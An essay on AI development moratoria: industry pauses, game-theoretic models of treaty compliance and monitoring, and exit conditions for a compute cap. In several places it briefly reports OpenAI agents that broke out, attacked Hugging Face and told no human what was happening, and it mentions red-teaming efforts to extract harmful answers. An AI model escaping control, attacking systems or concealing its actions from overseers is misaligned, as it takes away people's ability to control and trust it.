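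Other leading figures refused to join. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, preferred strict regulation. Baltimore worried that a moratorium would be hard to adapt as the science changed. The American and British academies instead set up an international commission to work out how a first trial could go ahead responsibly. In 2020 it concluded that the technique was not yet reliable enough.

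The two sides disagreed about the word "moratorium" and about how the restriction should end, but hardly anyone on either side wanted more edited babies at that time. A scientist tempted to follow He Jiankui would have found few allies, so the refusals probably did little immediate damage. But they left the field with a shared opinion instead of a commitment, and newcomers who never belonged to the community that formed the opinion are less likely to follow it than they would a commitment.

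### The ten-year call and the new companies

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Many of their members develop treatments that alter an existing patient's cells, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt that business too. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, hopes the effect on genetic medicine will be tiny but thinks nobody can stop the new embryo-editing companies, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

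Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised almost $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase. It says it will establish whether embryos can be edited safely before it sells anything. Nucleus Genomics, which already screens embryos for $9,999 at more than 165 clinics, is paying for editing research at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing eventually. Origin Genomics, a New York company, started in March 2026. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company is testing its repair of defective genes on cells and wants to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

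Law and money still hold these companies back. Many countries ban the use of edited embryos for reproduction, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. One venture capital firm told the Financial Times that ethical concerns would keep it from investing in the near future. Bootstrap Bio closed because it could not raise more money, which its founder said was harder in this field than in most. But he expected the first customers to be couples willing to travel to countries with looser rules. Supporters think editing could eventually cost about $5,000 an embryo, while some treatments for existing patients cost $2 million or more.

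General disapproval among investors slows a field down, but a company needs only a few wealthy backers who disagree. The more groups that are able to break a moratorium, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose each group has an independent 5% chance of breaking it. With five groups, the chance that at least one does is 23%, and with 20 groups it is 64%. The group that goes ahead is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, and nobody can easily correct that mistake if the danger can't be measured.

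Far fewer groups could break a halt on frontier AI training runs than a halt on embryo research, because a frontier run needs enormous numbers of chips, while an embryo laboratory needs modest equipment and a willing clinic. But if one company continued its large runs, each of the others would have a commercial reason to follow.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

Almost none of these restraints backed the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and no leading laboratory agreed to stop. AI companies do not depend on research grants or journal acceptance, and no law required them to stop. The letter also gave no way to tell before training whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, so the company may have met the letter's terms for a while without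 agreeing to them. Google was training its Gemini models that spring. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a rival AI company the same year.

Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. In his September 2026 essay, he asks "what would you do with the extra time?" and compares studying the models of that period to learning human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm might do. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

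Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported the first responses. Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down. The week before, the company had delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Many industry employees had wanted something similar since July. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures and describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

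This is far more support than the 2023 letter had from people able to act on it. But agreeing that the pace should slow doesn't commit a company to any particular action, and none of these statements sets a limit that a company could break. Amodei's only unconditional commitment in September was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. He wanted companies to coordinate on limits but warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law protects customers by generally stopping rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which can also make it harder for companies to comply with a shared pause.

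### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage StanislavKrym reposted, the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the adjustable values a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

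Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research in those weeks, so it can keep improving its methods and train a better model when the run starts. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress to study the waiting periods.

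| Measure | Estimate by | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Lifland | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
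| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods gain so little because researchers continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates rest on closely related models, so they are not independent. But even the largest estimate is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

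The measures still provide some evidence about compliance. A company can restrain itself without a law or an agreement when its leaders believe the danger is real and restraint doesn't hurt the company too much. Amodei also thinks that reputation spreads good practice. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety policy to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this practice but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while encouraging them to be careful.

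Anthropic could easily weaken the 14-day wait without openly breaking it, because it decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. The embedded evaluators could check these decisions but have no power to overrule them.

### When only one country slows down

Restraint is harder to secure between governments, because no court can easily punish them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, those ideas contribute less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

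The leader can therefore stop alone for up to a year without losing its place. Slowing down can be worse than stopping. Gan tests a rule that makes researchers use an older model, much like Anthropic's waiting period but with a lag measured in months. Without a follower, the rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a follower developing at full speed, it raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down late, when its models are most dangerous, and the follower nearly catches up with dangerous models of its own. These percentages come from an assumed scenario, but they are a reason to test a slowdown against what rivals might do before adopting it.

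### How long an agreement could hold

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each could advance in secret, and Gan uses the model to work out, in four steps, whether they would.

1. **The temptation.** Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that advances in secret without an answer gets 3.2, while the one that kept waiting gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race.
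2. **The response window.** If the follower cheats, the leader has to discover it and restart before the follower catches up. This window is 12 months at the start. Both countries go on adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The window falls to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years, although neither country's declared models have improved.
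3. **Deterrence.** Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. If the window is *w* months, the chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught gets only the 1.0 of a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when that chance reaches about 32%, which requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383.
4. **The price.** Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it. The highest rate they will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month.

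Together, the last two steps require a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. It shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of restraint after paying for it | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
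| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and cooperation would hold until month 31.8. The calculation stops there because only 4.2 months of the pause would remain, too few for the follower to catch up before the leader was due to restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

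### The assumptions behind the dates

Gan chose the four payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the risks of catastrophe that go into the payoffs. He states that no evidence guides two of the most important values, which make control over AI worth four times as much to a government as everything else about surviving. The six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that the leader can restart at once, that monitoring never produces a false alarm, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

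The date depends heavily on these inputs. Cooperation holds only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if compute doubles every three months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring. A verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5, because it makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable. The model is useful for showing that a pause can become fragile without any visible change, but its results vary too much for month 18.9 to be a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

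If monitoring in the model is just enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. A country that could not tolerate a rival's breakthrough would want far more monitoring.

### Would rivals defect?

Countries may be tempted to break a moratorium because one that secretly built much stronger AI might gain a lasting military advantage, after which nobody could punish it. A country might also defect out of fear that its rival had already started. Research on better methods is especially easy to hide, and Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns that such research could limit how long an agreement lasts. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons. Because nobody can measure the danger of the next model, a government that doubts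 the danger will focus mainly on what it could gain. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

The opposing argument is that a government that believed the warnings would have little reason to cheat, because a secret programme to build an uncontrollable AI would endanger its own country too. In Gan's example, a lone secret advance has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a government put that chance at 34% and everything else stayed the same, a successful secret advance would be worth no more to it than mutual restraint, and it would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors. A less worried government would still have to hide a large project from foreign intelligence and its own staff, and would gain little if its rival found out and restarted its own work. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal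 capacity, thinks the concentrated supply of chips gives governments significant leverage over anyone who tries to cheat. An AI agreement would also need only a few countries at first, whereas many laboratories could edit an embryo.

The second case is stronger for large training runs, which need many chips and people, and the first is stronger for research on better methods. Both depend heavily on what governments believe about the danger. Convincing evidence of the danger would partly replace inspection, but a moratorium on something unmeasurable would have less of that evidence. Even agreement about the danger would not guarantee compliance. Using the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, Gan finds that a leader who caught its rival cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than join such a deadly race. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart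 would not deter it.

Lifland wants to use a pause to negotiate with China, but if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei would keep restricting China's access to chips. In Gan's model, the leader can also gain time by protecting its ideas. Halving the rate at which those ideas reach the follower lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

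Negotiators could also limit the growth of computing power. The response window in Gan's model shrinks during a pause only because both countries keep adding chips. If they stopped, a secret programme launched in the second year would need as long to catch up as one launched on the first day, unless its researchers had found better methods in the meantime.

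## Ending the moratorium

Even countries that keep to a moratorium must eventually decide whether to lift it. Governments that stop whaling can count the whales to see whether the population has recovered, but they would have no similar measure after a halt to work on superintelligence. Suspicion of a danger can be enough to start a moratorium. Ending it safely takes evidence that the danger has passed, and the moratorium may forbid the experiments that would provide it. A few years without an incident would prove little, because nobody would have been building the systems that people feared.

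### Six kinds of ending

| Ending | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The six months in the open letter of 2023 | The date may come before anyone understands the danger |
| Expert consensus | The October 2025 statement on superintelligence | Someone has to choose the experts and decide how many must agree |
| A safety result | A safety method that passes agreed tests | The tests may miss the real danger |
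| Standing rules | The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding | Officials can delay the rules or write weak ones |
| Withdrawal | North Korea's departure from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | One country's exit can lead others to follow |
| None | Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | The ban may outlast the danger |

Standing rules are the easiest of these to recognise. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, for example, anyone could check whether the new agency had published the rules that would end the pause, but it would be harder to judge whether the rules were good. An administration that wanted faster development could issue weak rules within weeks, and one that disliked AI could leave the agency without staff.

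Sanders's earlier bill on data centres sets much broader conditions. Under the U.S. Senate draft, construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws ensuring, among other things, that AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity", that policies prevent job losses from AI, and that new data centres do not raise anyone's electricity bill. Courts could not easily decide whether a law ensures all this. But the draft also requires one of these laws to expressly end the moratorium, which is easy to check. In practice, the moratorium would end when Congress passed a law saying so. A later Congress could also end it without meeting the broader aims, since no Congress can bind the next.

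### Finke's comparison of exit conditions

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compared possible endings for a treaty that caps training compute. The treaty's members are the NATO countries and China, a few countries outside it have some ability to develop frontier AI, and no member can switch off another's chips. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which are conditions for raising the cap, from termination conditions, which end the treaty permanently.

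Past treaties offered few models for ending a moratorium. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states particular criteria that would void it entirely. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. This finding holds only if an expiry date or a notice of withdrawal does not count as a criterion. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, was due to lapse after 15 years unless the parties extended it. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one country's notice ended the agreement for everyone, as Japan's did in 1936. None of these treaties includes a test of whether it has achieved its purpose.

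Finke judges each condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy is whether the condition shows that people have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to satisfy it cheaply or opponents try to block it.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has come true.
- Preservation of sovereignty is whether a country still has a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before.

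Finke suggests giving accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades the conditions as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
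| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Several grades are open to doubt. Finke rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low in the discussion but medium in the table. He grades the absence of incidents high for verifiability, although he acknowledges that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused an incident. Someone who wanted to keep the treaty could also stage an incident. A database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, so negotiators would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count.

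The high accuracy grade for "progress in preparedness" is the most doubtful. The term covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. Finke does not recommend a specific preparedness condition and calls the best way to determine such progress an open problem. A goal can look accurate because it describes exactly what people want, but any test that negotiators write for it may be much less accurate. Conditions that the parties specify later receive no accuracy grade because nobody has written them yet.

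### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke nevertheless bases the recommendation on conditions that the parties would specify later. Finke's precedent is the 1985 ozone treaty, whose members were not yet sure what to restrict. They promised to do research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, Finke would impose the limits at the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

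The treaty would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

This plan gives experts time to learn before they commit themselves, but its outcome has no grade on the criterion that Finke considers most important. Its default also favours governments that want to resume development. Members have to agree on an extension, so if they agree on nothing, the treaty presumably ends after five years. Such a government could reject every proposal while its companies prepared for that date. Finke mentions a variation in which only some members would have to agree, which would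 remove that veto.

The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which an outside country suddenly buys enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. But the notice period also has to protect members from each other, and a country that leaves may already own the data centres it needs and, like the Soviet Union in 1961, may have prepared before announcing anything. Four months is also fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

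### What a safety result would have to show

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has more demanding conditions for lifting restrictions. These may include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Scher and his colleagues think meeting them could take decades and that even five years might not be enough.

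Finke describes several ways to make such conditions more precise. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty, though governments might reject its estimate. The council could instead publish a list of technical problems to solve. One problem might be to prove mathematically that a system obeys its safety requirements, and another might be to explain a model's outputs in terms of concepts that people understand.

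A simpler condition would be that a model resists attempts to make it misbehave. In one test Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system in ten test cases, and nobody succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that raised its limit after the first result would have relied on a safeguard that failed soon afterward.

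Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is even more pessimistic. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm. Westover writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work might continue with official approval. *We're Not Ready* raises a similar worry about a pause that ends because of "superficially attractive but insufficient protective measures". Both arguments are reasons not to promise that a safety case will end the moratorium, though neither shows that a good one will always be impossible.

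### Scientific consensus and public support

The October 2025 statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for superintelligence to stay prohibited until two conditions are met. As quoted in the findings of the U.S. Senate draft, these are "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. Neither condition is a technical test. Both are minimum requirements, so meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition.

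It also does not appoint anyone to certify them. National academies of science could do it, but the American and Chinese academies might disagree. A survey would need a rule about whom to ask, because the people who build frontier models know the most about them but often own shares in the companies they work for. The organisers would also have to decide what percentage counts as "broad consensus". In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and his colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything. If consensus allowed no more than 5% to hold that view, most of these respondents would have to change their minds. Finke recommends surveying American and Chinese experts but expects contradictory answers at first.

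Scientists would find it hard to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it. Engineers can agree that a new bridge will be safe because the same theory explains thousands of existing bridges. AI researchers would have to reason from weaker models, which may differ in important ways, such as not yet being able to deceive the people testing them. Researchers could still come to widely trust a theory if it correctly predicted how each slightly stronger model would behave. But testing those predictions requires building the models, so a complete prohibition might prevent scientists from reaching the consensus that would end it.

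Public support is easier to measure, since governments can hold votes and commission polls, but they would still have to decide which public counts. Superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya, who could not vote in an American referendum. The public could also be satisfied before the scientists are, for example if a company promised a cure for cancer, or could still object long after the scientists are satisfied. The statement requires both groups to be satisfied, so either can keep the prohibition in force.

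### How progress builds up during a pause

How a moratorium ends also affects how dangerous the ending is. A pause can create overhang, which is progress that builds up unused and that developers can release quickly afterwards. Suppose the computing power available to AI companies doubles every six months. Over a two-year pause it would double four times, reaching 16 times its starting level.

Without a pause, companies would have had the same amount of compute after two years, but they would probably have trained models with two, four and eight times the original compute along the way and could have learned from each. If a moratorium ends all at once, they can skip straight to the largest model.

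Lifting the limit in steps would restore the intermediate models. The table shows the largest permitted training run relative to the largest run at the start of the pause, which is set to 1, assuming that companies use as much compute as they are allowed and able to.

| Months since the start | No pause | Two-year pause, then no limit | Two-year pause, then a limit that doubles every three months |
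|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 30 | 32 | 32 | 4 |
| 36 | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 48 | 256 | 256 | 256 |

Compute keeps growing while the limit rises, so the limit takes two more years to catch up. If the limit doubled every month, it would catch up in less than five months, and regulators would have little time to study each new model.

Better methods can accumulate too. If research continued and cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the requirement would fall ninefold in two years. Together with the extra chips, this would let a company train as if it had 144 times its original compute. Larsen and colleagues warn that other developers could also steal such methods during the pause. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For instance, a company that has moved compute from research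 to customers can move it back.

One reply is that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Suppose a dangerous model would arrive in 12 months without a pause. After a two-year pause, the accumulated progress might cut those 12 months to two. The model would then arrive in month 26, 14 months later than without the pause. But researchers would have only two months, instead of a year, with the models that come just before the dangerous one. Whether the pause is still worthwhile depends on what the time is needed for. Improving security or negotiating a treaty mainly takes calendar time, while some alignment research may require those later models.

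Someone would also need to approve the steps. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which allows the next step once it is safe enough. He thinks green-lighting is harder to arrange internationally, because an institution that evaluates new models might have to share algorithms and other secrets among rival countries. Negotiators could agree on a halt first and leave approvals for later, but if the halt did not hold for long, they would need an approval process fairly soon.

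### Would AI development restart?

Some people fear that progress would stay stalled after a moratorium instead of surging. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to revive, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter". wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) sees little risk that a stopped field would stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Leicht worries instead that countries would restart in a worse position than when they stopped.

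The fears of an AI winter and of an overhang cannot both be fully justified. If investors stop paying for chips, compute will not grow sixteenfold during the pause, and if they keep paying, the industry has not collapsed. Past scientific pauses partly support KatjaGrace, since work on recombinant DNA and bird flu resumed soon after researchers had permission. But neither field depended on private investment nearly as much as frontier AI does. An investor who knew when and how the limit might rise would have more reason to wait, which is another argument for a clear exit clause.

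### "Pause to do what?"

In *Pause AI Development NOW* (3 September 2026), Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He described the OpenAI agents that had broken out in July and stressed that none had told a human what was happening. He argued that AI companies admit they cannot fully control their technology, so letting them make it more advanced would be irresponsible. He also quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had written that many of the agents "knowingly and strategically sacrificed themselves" for shared goals.

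Patel objected to how Sanders used his words. "I think pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover," he wrote, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He thought a pause might be important at some point, but that its supporters needed to explain clearly what it was for: "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to ensure that the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, reliably aligned and capable enough to align their successors. He also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it.

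*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the pause would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules. That partly answers Patel's question, but Patel is mainly asking about the technical work, and the announcement does not explain how a regulator would know which rules make AI safe. Larsen and Dean want to use the year gained by their compute cap to set up a more durable agreement. Lifland would use a pause to show China that the United States is serious, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

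On Patel's podcast in November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for acting sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. He sees roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If companies wait until they have a very powerful model and then delay using it, he thinks there is a good chance that someone will steal the model or the methods behind it. Companies can therefore use a pause to improve security, which doesn't require stronger models.

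Patel's plan also depends on good timing. To pause just before an intelligence explosion, people would have to recognise that one was about to start, and METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. An immediate pause does not need that forecast, but Patel is right that it needs a purpose. Without one, nobody can tell whether the time has been well spent or when to end the pause. A pause for security work could end when outside attackers repeatedly failed to steal a test file. A pause until AI is "reliably aligned" would need a much better test than anyone has now.

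### Testing an exit clause

Suppose a group of countries has capped training runs at 10²⁴ operations. An invented exit clause might read:

1. A panel of 15 experts shall publish, within 18 months, the safety tests that would justify a higher limit. No country may name more than three members.
2. Any country may request a review once a year, and the panel shall vote within 90 days. If at least ten members find that developers have passed the tests, the limit doubles.
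3. If a model trained under a raised limit causes an incident of a kind listed in the annex, the limit returns to its previous level for six months.
4. After five years, the countries shall vote on whether to end the limit or keep it for two more years. If neither option wins two thirds of the votes, the limit doubles and they vote again two years later.
5. A country may leave with 12 months' notice and shall admit inspectors until the notice expires.

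A government that wanted the moratorium to end would first try to control the panel. Four allied countries could name 12 of the 15 experts and win every review, so the clause also needs a limit for each alliance. The government might then encourage its companies to train models to pass the tests. The panel could keep some questions secret, but companies would soon learn what kind of questions to expect. Blocking the vote after five years would gain little. If compute doubled every six months, companies would have about 1,000 times as much compute as at the start, but the limit would only double. The government would probably do better to leave. The notice period would give the other members a year to respond, three times as long as Finke recommends, but it would also delay a member that had a good reason to leave.

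A government that wanted to keep the moratorium would have an easier time. Six experts can block an increase, so it would need only one ally. This is deliberate, because wrongly raising the limit could do more harm than wrongly keeping it. But the government's experts could also prevent the panel from publishing any tests, and then no review could succeed for five years. The drafters could fix this by moving the first vote to the third year if the panel missed its deadline. The government might also provoke an incident, as Finke warns. Because the penalty is limited to six months, the government would have to do this repeatedly, and the chance of exposure would grow each time.

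The default in the fourth paragraph favours this second government too, since a limit that doubles every two years falls further behind the available compute. If the moratorium lapsed when nobody agreed, that would favour the government that wanted it to end. Drafters can choose a default in between by changing how often the limit doubles, but each automatic increase allows a larger model without evidence that it is safe.

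For a moratorium on artificial consciousness, the panel would have no tests to publish. The countries could still set an end date, such as Metzinger's 2050, or hold a vote. Unless someone had found a way to detect consciousness by then, they would be deciding how much risk to accept with little more evidence than they had at the start.
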